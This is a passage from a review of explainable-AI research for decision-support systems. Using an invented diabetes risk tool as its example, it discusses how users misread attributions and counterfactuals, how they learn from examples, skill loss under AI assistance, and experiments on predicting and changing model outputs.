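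The fourth claim is plausible for exercise, so a patient who misreads the bar may still do the right thing. With other features, the same misreading could cause harm. Suppose the tool also used prescriptions, and it predicted a higher risk for patients taking a drug that lowers blood glucose because people who take it tend to have diabetes. A patient who stopped taking the drug would lower her predicted risk but damage her health.

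A feature can receive an attribution even when it is neither a cause nor a consequence of the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows how this happens when the feature and the outcome both affect a third variable that the model uses. For example, diabetes and a recent meal both raise blood glucose. A tool that predicts diabetes from a patient's glucose reading and the size of her breakfast would subtract points for a large breakfast, because the meal accounts for part of her high reading. If she mistook the negative attribution for a protective effect, she might start eating larger breakfasts.

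Researchers make this mistake too. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examined business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% of them interpreted the results in problematic ways. It criticises, for example, the claim that features with positive average SHAP values have positive effects on the outcome.

Counterfactual explanations can mislead people too. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors, from having an advanced degree to owning an office plant. The first group heard nothing about AI. The second learned that an AI had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also read a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the AI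 would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

The third group recommended the changes more strongly than the other two. It did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than the second group did, so the counterfactuals seem to have changed people's beliefs about causes in particular. The effect was fairly small, and it was not significant for the degree or for working in the private or public sector, which people already regarded as causes.

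A warning can reduce the problem. In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn gave some participants a note stating that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes a higher salary. Participants who read the note with the counterfactuals made weaker recommendations than those who read the counterfactuals alone. Their recommendations were about as strong as those of participants who saw only a prediction. This supports the advice of Jin and colleagues to warn users that changing an important feature may not change the real outcome. But a warning only stops the patient from drawing the wrong conclusion and doesn't give her the advice she wants on what to do.

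In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit-limit decision. Participants often filled gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions without noticing. Giving them more explanations, in a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct the misunderstanding. The researchers therefore built a chatbot that detects when a question goes beyond the current explanation, tells the user why that explanation can't answer it, and provides one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, this chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

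If the diabetes patient asked such a chatbot whether she should work on her longest bar first, it could reply that the bars compare her with the average person and do not show the effect of a change. It could then calculate her result for 4 hours of exercise. The answer would still be about the tool's output. For the chatbot to say anything about her health, the developers would have to add an explicit causal model of how exercise, weight and glucose affect each other and the disease, which Sarpong and Commey call for.

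## Explanations for learning

People who use a decision-support system can learn how it behaves and how to do the task better themselves. After a year with a diabetes risk tool, a doctor may be able to predict which patients it will flag. She has learned to do the task better only if she also judges risk more accurately without the tool.

Understanding how a tool works can harm a doctor's judgment. If the tool overestimates risk for muscular patients, a doctor who mistakes its formula for medical knowledge will correctly predict its output for a weightlifter but overestimate the weightlifter's actual risk.

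Lim and colleagues use "generalise and learn" to mean the first kind of learning, in which the user forms a general picture of how the system would behave in similar cases. Most experiments that measure learning, including those that provide the best evidence, test the second kind, so the pathways below rest mainly on theory.

### Induction from three probabilities

Lim and colleagues propose two pathways, induction and analogy. In induction, the user generalises from how often an outcome occurs. The table shows the three probabilities the user can use, illustrated by invented figures for the patient with the 69% risk.

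| Probability | Facts about the patient that it uses | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | None | 20% of all patients have diabetes |
| Conditional | Some: she is over 55 and has a BMI above 30 | 45% of such patients have diabetes |
| Posterior | All four features | The tool gives her a risk of 69% |

The doctor learns more from comparing these figures than from any one of them. The rise from 20% to 45% tells her that older, heavier patients have a much higher risk, which she can apply to the next such patient. If the tool is accurate, the further rise to 69% must come mostly from this patient's glucose level and lack of exercise. (The 20% also helps against the common bias of ignoring base rates.)

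However, the first two figures are based on how many people have the disease, while the third is an output of the tool. To learn how the tool assesses older, heavier patients, the doctor would need its average prediction for them. If that average were 60% when only 45% have diabetes, the tool would be overestimating the group's risk.

Somebody also has to choose the group. The patient belongs to many others, such as women and people who exercise for an hour a week, and the share with diabetes varies between them. A narrower group resembles her more closely but contains fewer people. If only eight past patients match her on all four features, one more case of diabetes among them raises the share by 12.5 percentage points.

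### Analogy from four kinds of example

Analogy is reasoning from one case to another. Lim and colleagues consider it simpler than induction but narrower, because the user looks at one case at a time. The table combines their types of example with the definitions used by Jin and colleagues. The "current case" is the patient with the 69% risk, and the cases in the last column are invented.

| Kind of example | Features compared with the current case | Prediction compared with the current case | How to select it | Example |
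|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar case | Similar | Same or different | Smallest distance from the current case | Age 62, glucose 6.4, BMI 32, 1 hour of exercise: 66%, flag |
| Prototype | Similar or different | Same | Median of the cases with that prediction | Age 58, glucose 7.5, BMI 31, 1.5 hours: 77%, flag |
| Case near the boundary | Similar or different | The one the user wants | Has the desired prediction, but only just | Age 35, glucose 7.5, BMI 30, 3 hours: 49%, no flag |
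| Counter-example | Similar | Different | Smallest distance among cases with another prediction | Age 58, glucose 6.4, BMI 32, 4 hours: 42%, no flag |

Jin and colleagues call counter-examples "counterfactual examples". Their definition also allows invented cases, which have no later outcome to learn from. A system can also show a prototype of the other prediction, so that the user sees a typical unflagged patient.

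The prototype shows what flagged patients usually look like. The case near the boundary shows that a fairly high glucose level doesn't always lead to a flag, at least in someone young. The counter-example shows that small differences can change the result, but not which difference matters most. To find that out, a learner would need several such pairs, or a display of how much each difference contributes.

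The usefulness of examples also depends on what the system counts as similar. Microsoft warns designers against showing too few or too many examples, and against using similarity criteria that mean nothing to users. For instance, a doctor would learn little from patients whom the system had matched by the date of their blood tests.

### When similar cases get different predictions

Participants in the EUCA interviews understood similar examples intuitively, but were easily confused when the examples had different predictions. In the bird task, one participant complained that the card could mean "this or this or this", and another found it offered too many choices. A third worried that the counterfactual card, which put two similar birds side by side, would "make me remember the wrong thing". Typical examples of different birds are easier to tell apart, and one participant thought such clear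 categories would help people remember them.

Removing the confusing cases would also remove much of what there is to learn. Someone who sees only prototypes learns that flagged patients tend to have high glucose levels and exercise little, but not where the boundary between flagged and unflagged patients lies. It seems better to start with prototypes and introduce close pairs later. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest showing counterfactual examples only on demand, and they recommend tables for comparing cases feature by feature.

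Some users ask for contrasts that confuse others. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants who had worked with example-based explanations suggested adding examples with a different correct answer, or highlighting the features that differ between an example and the current case.

Some of the confusion with the diabetes tool would come from its labels, which make patients just above and just below the threshold look like opposites. Printing the percentages beside the labels would help.

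### Do examples teach people about the model?

The largest experiment on this, *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019), measured what people felt they had learned. It involved 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a neural network tries to recognise what the user is drawing. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users saw drawings from its training data. Some saw "normative" examples and others saw "comparative" ones, which Jin and colleagues class as similar and counterfactual examples respectively.

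Users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve users' opinions, and Cai and colleagues suggest this was because the examples sometimes exposed the system's limitations. If so, the users with the lower opinion may have learned more. We can't tell from the ratings, because they don't measure whether either group could predict which drawings the network would recognise.

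Other evidence suggests that examples can make a system look better than it is. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments, with 349 participants in total, in which people judged a classifier's errors to be more correct when the errors were explained with similar cases. A person who accepts an error as correct may then generalise from it.

People's preferences are no better a guide to which explanations help them perform well. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition*, 7 of the 11 participants who preferred feature-based explanations performed better with example-based ones.

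A proper test of learning takes place without the explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes one such test, a simulation test for image classifiers, in which participants study five images with the model's prediction and an explanation, then predict the model's output for seven new images without explanations.

Learning how one model behaves can also mislead people about another. *Transferable XAI* (2026) found that participants who had learned how an AI made predictions in one domain overgeneralised to a second. A doctor who moves from the diabetes tool to a heart-disease tool could similarly wrongly assume that exercise counts equally in both. Participants found separate explanations for the two domains hard to remember. Explanations of how the factors changed between domains helped them relate the two, though some still preferred separate explanations because they were easier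 to understand.

### Learning the task with and without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn while an AI helps them decide. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times, in a pre-test question, a question with the help being tested, and a post-test question without help. The AI was simulated and always right.

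The researchers measured learning as normalised change. For someone who improves, this is the share of the possible improvement that she achieves:

learning = (post-test − pre-test) / (1 − pre-test)

A participant who goes from 50% to 60% correct scores 0.2. (For someone who gets worse, the researchers divided the change by the pre-test score instead.)

Each participant experienced three conditions. Two involved no AI, and participants learned whether they were right after they answered, but only one of these included a short explanation. The third condition varied between experiments.

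| AI help | Participants | Learning with AI help | Learning with feedback only | Learning with feedback and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before the choice | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own choice first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

People made better decisions when they had any of the three kinds of AI help. Only the explanation without a recommendation led to more learning than simple feedback, and a repeat of that experiment with new participants confirmed the result.

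Gajos and Mamykina attribute this to how deeply people think about what they read. If the screen shows which meal has more fat, a participant can choose it without reading about avocados. If it shows only that avocados are a source of fat, she has to find the avocado and draw the conclusion herself. The researchers took the idea from studies of navigation aids. In one, people found their way equally well with and without arrows showing them where to turn, but learned more about the route without the arrows.

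The first experiment supports this account particularly well, because its explanations had the same wording with and without the AI. People learned from them when they came as feedback on an answer, but not when they came with a recommendation. The second experiment is harder to explain, because participants had already committed to an answer and so had a reason to compare it with the AI's. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that participants may have simply accepted or rejected the recommendation, or treated the explanation as optional reading.

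The explanations in these experiments were facts about food rather than descriptions of a model. A bar chart with "+0.8" beside glucose contains no comparable fact about diabetes, so a doctor shown the chart without the tool's 69% prediction might learn much less than the participants did. The AI also made no mistakes, the stakes were low, and participants took the post-test within minutes. People who enjoy demanding thought learned more from the explanation alone (0.39) than those who enjoy it less (0.26).

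### Explaining the difference from what people would choose

Users can still learn when a system gives them a recommendation, if the explanation addresses what they would have got wrong. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. They worked alone on the first five characters, with or without an AI on the next 14, and alone on the last five. The AI was right in about 71% of cases.

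One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. The AI suggests pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and indoor setting. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers trained a second model on laypeople's unaided choices to find the likely wrong answer.

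The figures below are the shares of correct answers in the final unaided round, adjusted for how well participants did at the start.

| Condition | Correct without help |
|---|---|
| No AI at any point | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own earlier choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the predicted contrast than from the ordinary explanation, and their assisted decisions were no less accurate. The ordinary explanation was not significantly better than no AI.

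Contrasting the AI's choice with the participant's actual choice did not teach significantly more than the ordinary explanation, even though it addresses the participant's own mistake. Participants also felt less competent and less independent than when the contrast was with a predicted choice. Buçinca and colleagues had expected people to dislike an AI that criticises each decision after they have made it.

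### What remains when the AI is gone

Several recent experiments gave people AI help and then took it away. Learning suffered most clearly when chatbots supplied whole solutions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school students. Compared with students who never had GPT-4, those with access scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it.

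In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved 15 fraction problems, and about half of the participants had an assistant that would give them the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved fewer of these and skipped more, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

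Both experiments randomly assigned who got the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) instead let people choose whether to ask for help with logic puzzles. Those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute when they later worked alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This evidence is weaker because people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask.

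The main opposing evidence comes from *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports two hospital experiments in China with 576 medical trainees who were learning to recognise lung cancer on CT scans. The AI outlined the suspicious spot, gave a probability of cancer and listed measurements such as the spot's volume. It classified 25 of the 30 test scans correctly.

In the first experiment, some trainees saw the AI's output during a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. They later classified 71.0% of the test scans correctly without it, compared with 67.8% for trainees who never had the AI. In the second, one group learned even though the AI showed them its answer for each of the first 15 scans. On the remaining 15, without the AI, these trainees were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had worked alone throughout.

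Another group in the second experiment saw the outlined spot and the probability during the workshop, but not the measurements. These trainees scored 82.4% without the AI, so they learned from something close to labelled examples. He et al. describe this effect as weaker than the one with full information in their first experiment, but the gain was larger in percentage points (4.6 compared with 3.2). The two groups were tested on different sets of scans, so the comparison doesn't show how much the measurements added.

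The trainees probably learned because they could not finish the task by copying. They had the scan in front of them, knew that the AI could be wrong, and could win money for accuracy. Those who had the AI for the first 15 scans disagreed with it 76% of the time when it was wrong. In the fraction experiment, by contrast, participants could type "answer?" and move on. He et al. also report that in earlier studies the losses were mainly among people who received complete solutions, while people who got hints lost less.

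A system can also withhold too much help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a semester-long trial with 329 participants in which novices who received only prompts to reflect often failed to act on them.

### A decision or a lesson?

Many users do not want to learn the task. One participant in the EUCA diabetes task did not need the exact number, only to know that the risk was high and that it was time to act. Another did not expect to be able to judge the AI's medical reasoning and would have settled for knowing how accurate it was. A patient who checks her risk once a year would find it a nuisance if the system hid the result so that she could work it out herself. Buçinca and colleagues similarly argue that a teacher can slow students down on purpose, but that doing the same to professionals making real decisions may be unacceptable.

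The argument is weaker for people who use a system every day. They need skill to notice the system's errors, and they may not realise that they are losing that skill. Buçinca and colleagues cite a company where accountants' loss of skills became apparent only when the company discontinued software they had relied on for years. A paper by He and colleagues adds that the harm from lost expertise appears later and falls mostly on workers, not on the managers who decide to adopt the AI.

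A hospital could separate the two uses. For current patients, the diabetes tool would show its result at once. For training, doctors would estimate the risk of past patients before seeing the tool's figure, an explanation and what happened to each patient. Doctors need to see the outcome because the tool's figure can be wrong, and with current patients they may wait years to find out whether it was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 experiments on people working with AI and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling them the true outcome. It found tentative evidence that joint performance was better in experiments that included this feedback, but this doesn't prove that the feedback caused the improvement.

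## Explanations for predicting and controlling outcomes

Predicting a decision-support system means knowing what it will output for a given case, and controlling it means knowing which inputs would produce the output a user wants. A doctor who has used the diabetes tool for a year may correctly expect it to flag her next patient without knowing how much exercise would remove the flag. A patient who knows only that four hours of exercise a week would remove her flag can change her result but can't predict what the tool will output for other patients.

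Lim and colleagues treat prediction and control as one goal, and the term "counterfactual simulation" is used for tests of both. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a paper on language models, distinguishes it from forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for an input. In the paper's counterfactual simulation, she sees a case with its output and an explanation, then predicts the output after someone else alters the case. Both tasks test prediction. Lim's group uses "counterfactual simulation" for a test of control, in which the participant has to alter the case herself so that the output changes.

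### Rules, counterfactuals and what-if tools

Lim and colleagues propose three ways for users to predict and control outcomes. A user can read the system's full set of rules and deduce the output for any case. She can read a counterfactual to learn what would have to differ in the current case for the output to change. She can also enter values into a what-if tool and see the result.

A full rule set serves both prediction and control, but Lim and colleagues warn that a large one is tedious to read. Even the diabetes tool would need a large one, because the amount of exercise that removes the flag depends on the other three features. The patient with the 69% risk would need about 3 hours 40 minutes of exercise a week, plus 16 minutes for each extra 0.1 of glucose. A rule list short enough to read could only approximate this. Rules work better for systems with real cut-offs, such as a hospital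 protocol that orders a test for everyone over 65.

A counterfactual is much shorter but covers only one case. Users can test any case with a what-if tool, but they have to think of the right one to try.

### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

A counterfactual search looks for the nearest input that gets a different prediction. Let x be the patient's record, x′ an altered record, and sᵢ the typical difference between people on feature i. The search then has to

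minimise Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / sᵢ, subject to prediction(x′) ≠ prediction(x)

Dividing by sᵢ puts hours, years and BMI points on a common scale. Suppose the typical differences are 1 for glucose, 4 for BMI, 2 hours for exercise and 15 years for age. The search moves in steps of 0.1 for glucose and 1 for the other features. The table shows the results for the patient with the 69% risk as the developer adds limits.

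| Limits on the search | Nearest record without a flag | Distance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Glucose 5.5, age 59 | 1.07 | 49.3% |
| Age fixed | Glucose 5.4 | 1.10 | 48.0% |
| Age and glucose fixed | 4 hours of exercise | 1.50 | 47.5% |
| Age and glucose fixed, at most 3 hours of exercise | 3 hours of exercise, BMI 30 | 1.75 | 47.5% |

Without limits, the search recommends a lower glucose level and being a year younger. Lowering glucose to the average of 5.5 brings the risk to exactly 50%, which the tool still flags, and one year of age is the smallest further change that brings it below 50%.

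Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, describe two kinds of limit that researchers have proposed. Some features, such as age, are immutable. Others can change but are hard to act on. A loan applicant can ask for less money, for example, but cannot easily fix a long-standing bad credit rating. Glucose is also hard to act on, because a patient cannot just decide to have a level of 5.4. When the search must leave both age and glucose unchanged, it suggests raising exercise from 1 to 4 hours. If the patient has time for only 3 hours, it also suggests a BMI of 30.

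The scale also affects the advice. If the developer had set the typical difference in BMI at 8 instead of 4, the search with age and glucose fixed would have suggested a BMI of 24 and no extra exercise. For a woman 1.65 metres tall, that means losing about 25 kilograms. This would count as a smaller change than three more hours of exercise a week, so distance is a poor measure of effort.

Some methods choose counterfactuals first by how few features they change, then by their distance from the original input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a search that samples many inputs around the original, keeps those with a different prediction and picks the one with the fewest altered features, using distance only to break ties. This works for opaque models because it only has to run the model. But users may not want the fewest changes. Warren and colleagues cite a study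 in which participants seemed to prefer counterfactuals that changed three or four features.

Researchers have proposed more than 100 ways to generate counterfactuals, and most claims about which ones suit users rest on intuition. Warren and colleagues report that only 21% of the 117 papers in a review on the subject included any test with users.

### Trying values

With a what-if tool, the patient searches by trying different values herself. If she enters 2 hours of exercise, the tool returns a risk of 62%. At 3 hours it returns 55%, and at 4 hours 47.5%. She reaches the same answer as the counterfactual search and also sees that each extra hour lowers her risk by about 7 percentage points, which a single counterfactual would not show.

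Whether the patient finds an answer this way depends on which values she thinks to try. If she stops at 2 hours because the flag is still there, she may conclude that exercise doesn't help. If she changes only one feature at a time, she won't discover that 3 hours of exercise and a BMI of 30 are enough together. A designer could avoid both problems by opening the tool with the nearest counterfactual already filled in and letting her adjust it to suit her.

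A what-if tool also predicts the output for its user, so a patient might become good at controlling the output without being able to predict any of it herself. This matters only if she will have to manage without the tool.

### A changed prediction and a changed outcome

A prediction may determine whether an applicant gets a loan. If the lender approves everyone above a certain score, an applicant who crosses the cut-off by requesting less money gets the loan. The diabetes tool's prediction determines only whether the patient is flagged. She could remove the flag by entering exercise she has not done, but her health would not change.

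Even if she exercises more, her actual risk may not fall as much as her predicted risk, because the formula does not establish causes. The house seller's case lies between the loan and the diabetes flag. A new kitchen may raise the tool's estimate, and a buyer who relies on the tool may pay more, but other buyers may not.

The nearest counterfactual is designed to take the patient only just past the threshold, so at 4 hours of exercise the tool still predicts almost even odds of diabetes. A display that shows only "no longer high risk" would hide this. A doctor who wants a larger reduction can set a lower target risk for the search. To reach a predicted risk of 30% through exercise alone, this patient would need about 6.5 hours a week.

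### Can attributions serve this goal?

Lim and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no explanation based on feature attributions that could specifically satisfy the goal of prediction and control. They saw this as a big gap in XAI research, given how popular attributions are.

The diabetes tool is a counterexample. If a display shows the patient's exercise, the average, and her attribution for exercise, she can divide the attribution by the difference between her exercise and the average. This gives the slope of −0.3 points per hour, which she can use to work out how much more exercise she needs. A bar chart that shows only the attributions would not be enough, and it might mislead her, because glucose has the longest bar but bringing her glucose to the average does not remove the flag.

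This calculation works because the model is additive and each feature has a constant slope. Suppose a second tool adds 0.6 points for anyone who exercises less than 2 hours a week and otherwise ignores exercise. The patient's score then drops to 0.2 at 2 hours and stays there, so her risk remains 55% however much more she exercises. But her attributions are the same as before, so the division again gives −0.3 points per hour and wrongly suggests that 4 hours would remove the flag. Her values, the averages and her attributions are not enough to tell the two tools apart.

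*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for models with even mild flexibility, attributions from complete and linear methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients do not guarantee that a user will do better than random guessing at inferring how the model responds to a changed input, or at finding a change that would reverse a decision. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and linear if a feature that does not interact with others gets the attribution it would have on its own. Such a guarantee would require strong assumptions about the data or about how the model learned.

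A different kind of attribution could be designed to point users towards a change that works, but *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) shows that, for some models, no attribution method can always do this and also give similar people similar attributions.

For example, a hypothetical lender refuses requests between £10,000 and £14,000, because smaller loans go through a quick scheme and larger ones through a secured scheme. Applicants can change their request by at most £3,000. An applicant who asks for £10,500 can therefore succeed only by asking for less, so the attribution should be negative, while one who asks for £13,500 can succeed only by asking for more, so it should be positive. If the attribution changes smoothly between these amounts, it must be zero for some applicant in the middle, who then gets no direction even though a change would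 work.

These theorems are about what a method can guarantee across a whole class of models. Experiments are needed to find out whether attributions help people with a particular model.

### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They used two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output for new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for an altered case, first without an explanation of its output for the original case and then with one.

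Participants never had to predict the model's output for a case whose explanation they had, since many explanations reveal that output. The model was also wrong in half of the cases, so participants could not score well just by knowing the true answer. The table shows how many percentage points participants gained from the explanations.

| Explanation | Census records, both tests | Forward test, both models | Counterfactual test, both models |
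|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Path to a counterfactual | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| The other four combined | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these gains, only those from LIME on census records and prototypes in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. No explanation made a significant difference for film reviews. Including the film-review comparisons, Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, so one of the two significant gains could be due to chance. The margins of error are also wide, at roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so some of the other explanations may help too.

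LIME produces attributions, so its result counts against the part of Lim and colleagues' claim about prediction. The study did not test control, because participants never had to find a change themselves.

The path to a counterfactual brought no clear gain on the test about altered cases. One likely reason is that it shows a single way to change the output, while the test asked about different alterations. Anchors has a similar weakness. For one film review, its rule depended on the word "bittersweet". The altered review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and gave participants no basis for predicting the output.

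Showing people the model itself is the most complete explanation, but it doesn't always help them predict the model's output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, in which a linear model estimated the prices of New York apartments. In the first, the model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its formula or saw it as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and estimates. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones.

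Participants who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest prediction errors, while those who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest, doing worse than people who saw no formula. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, produced the same pattern. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, although they noticed the problem with eight features only after seeing the results. If they are right, reading a full set of rules helps only when the set is very small. Better prediction also did not make participants more likely to follow good estimates or correct bad ones.

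### "If" or "because"

A system can present the same fact as a counterfactual or as a cause. Warren and colleagues tested both types of explanation on 127 people, using a simulated app that judged whether somebody was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units rather than 4. Another read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Participants predicted the app's verdict for 40 people and received feedback, then predicted it for 40 others without feedback or explanations.

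The counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group, which received no explanations, 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant, and it was small. The groups differed more in their opinions. Participants found counterfactuals considerably more satisfying than causal explanations and trusted the app more when it gave counterfactuals.

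With practice, participants also became better at judging cases by gender or by whether the person had eaten, but not by units, weight or drinking time. Warren and colleagues suggest that features with many possible values are harder to learn. All four features of the diabetes tool have many possible values, so its patients may find it difficult to generalise even from clear counterfactuals.

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four further experiments with a similar app and with one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. Participants again found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but did not predict the app's decisions any more accurately with them. In the second experiment, participants made their own decisions about each case instead of predicting the app's,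 and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did.

When the app was wrong, participants were less accurate about alcohol, a familiar subject, than about chemicals, both in predicting the app's verdicts and in making their own decisions. People who know a subject may expect the sensible verdict and so fail to predict a different one. If the same is true of doctors, they could find it especially hard to predict a medical tool's mistakes.

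Every counterfactual in these studies described a change that would have reversed the result, but participants never had to find or use such a change. The studies therefore provide no direct evidence on whether counterfactuals help people control outcomes, the purpose designers most often recommend them for.

### How people read importance and attribution displays

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use explanation displays to predict a model's output. An importance display shows only how strongly each feature supported the output, while an attribution display also shows which features counted against it. Twenty students thought aloud while using the displays, and 335 people then took part online. Participants predicted the outputs of models that classified wines, forests and people's incomes from five features each.

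With the attribution display, all the students roughly added up the bars on each side and chose the side with the larger total, often looking only at the longest bars. With the importance display, students used several methods. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values on the important features, and others worked out a direction for each feature from memory and then added them up. A few ignored the values and looked only for patterns in the importance scores, such as one feature outranking another. This is unreliable because a feature's importance depends on its value. Some students gave up on the display.

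The online participants were tested both with and without the display they had trained on. The table shows their percentages of correct predictions.

| Training and test | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, display visible | 85.8 | 94.7 | 83.8 |
| Importance, display visible | 80.1 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| Attributions, display removed | 79.7 | 56.6 | 66.7 |
| Importance, display removed | 73.7 | 58.6 | 69.1 |
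| No display at any point | 68.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

Participants could score highly in the top row without understanding the models, because the bars explain the output they had to predict and adding them up gives the answer. Hase and Bansal's design prevents this. On the forest data, accuracy dropped from 94.7% to 56.6% without the display, no better than for people who had never seen one. In normal use, a doctor sees the prediction next to the bars and gains nothing from being able to work it out.

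Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that training with either display had a lasting benefit, but their detailed results support this only weakly. Of the six comparisons between people who had lost a display and people who never had one, only the one for importance on the wine data was significant.

### Changing the output

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested control directly. They had 340 people first predict a model's output for 40 cases, then try to reverse its output in 40 more by changing one feature. The models classified wines and mushrooms. Each participant had a small decision tree, a linear formula with a weight for each feature, or a mixture of both. Another 300 people had failed a comprehension check, so the results apply to people who could at least read the displays.

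| Task | Result for wine | Result for mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, explanation visible | Rules 74.8% | Rules 78.7%, weights 65.6% |
| Predict, explanation hidden | Weights 72.3%, rules 63.9% | Rules 63.9% |
| Change the output | Weights 43.6%, rules 26.8% | No significant difference |

The best explanation for prediction was not always the best for control. On the mushroom data, rules were clearly better for predicting the output while participants could see them, but not for changing it. Participants given rules predicted less well from memory, while those given weights predicted about equally well with or without the explanation in view. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think weights did better on the wine data because its features have a more linear effect.

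Participants succeeded less often at changing the output than at predicting it. Chance explains part of this gap, because a guess between two labels is right half the time, while a random change to one feature often leaves the output unchanged. But the students who thought aloud in a preliminary study also found changing the output demanding. Some calculated the change they needed from the weights, some moved a feature across a threshold in the tree, and others repeated an earlier change whether or not it suited the new case.

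The wine result does not refute Lim and colleagues' 2019 claim, because weights are slopes rather than attributions. A weight gives the change in score per unit of a feature, and for most models attributions lack this information. The result does count against their preference for rules as the more actionable explanation, at least for models that are close to linear.

The explanations in this experiment were also simplified versions of the models and matched their outputs in only 90% of cases. A change that just crosses the explanation's threshold may therefore fall short of the model's. In computer simulations of participants, changes that went further past the explanation's threshold succeeded more often. A developer can address this problem by running each suggested change through the actual model before showing it to a patient.

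## Explanations for better decisions and well-placed trust

A doctor who uses the diabetes tool may settle on a diagnosis before looking at all the facts, or accept the tool's advice when it is wrong. Designers have tried to prevent both mistakes with explanations that either correct known weaknesses in how people reason or help them judge when to trust the system. Some researchers now think the recommendation itself causes many of these mistakes, and want to show evidence instead.

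### Four biases and their remedies

Wang and colleagues start from the dual-process model in psychology, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive mode (System 1) that relies on mental shortcuts and a slow, analytical one (System 2). An experienced doctor's shortcuts are often right, but they can lead to errors when she is tired, hurried or overconfident. Psychologists have described more than 50 such shortcuts, and Wang and colleagues address four of the resulting biases. The examples in the table are invented.

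| Bias | How it could mislead a doctor | Explanation that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness: judging by resemblance | A slim patient looks like her healthy patients, so she rules out diabetes | Prototypes of each outcome, with their differences from this patient |
| Availability: overestimating what is memorable | She recently missed a case of diabetes and now suspects it in everyone who is tired | The base rate: 20% of all patients have diabetes |
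| Anchoring: fixing on an early figure or idea | She blames a patient's tiredness on overwork and stops looking | Attributions for several outcomes; counterfactuals |
| Confirmation: looking only for support | She suspects diabetes and asks only about its symptoms | Findings before the prediction; the base rate |

The biases and most of the remedies come from an article by Lighthall and others on decision-making in intensive care, which advised doctors on how to correct their own thinking. Wang and colleagues put that advice on the screen so that busy doctors don't have to remember it.

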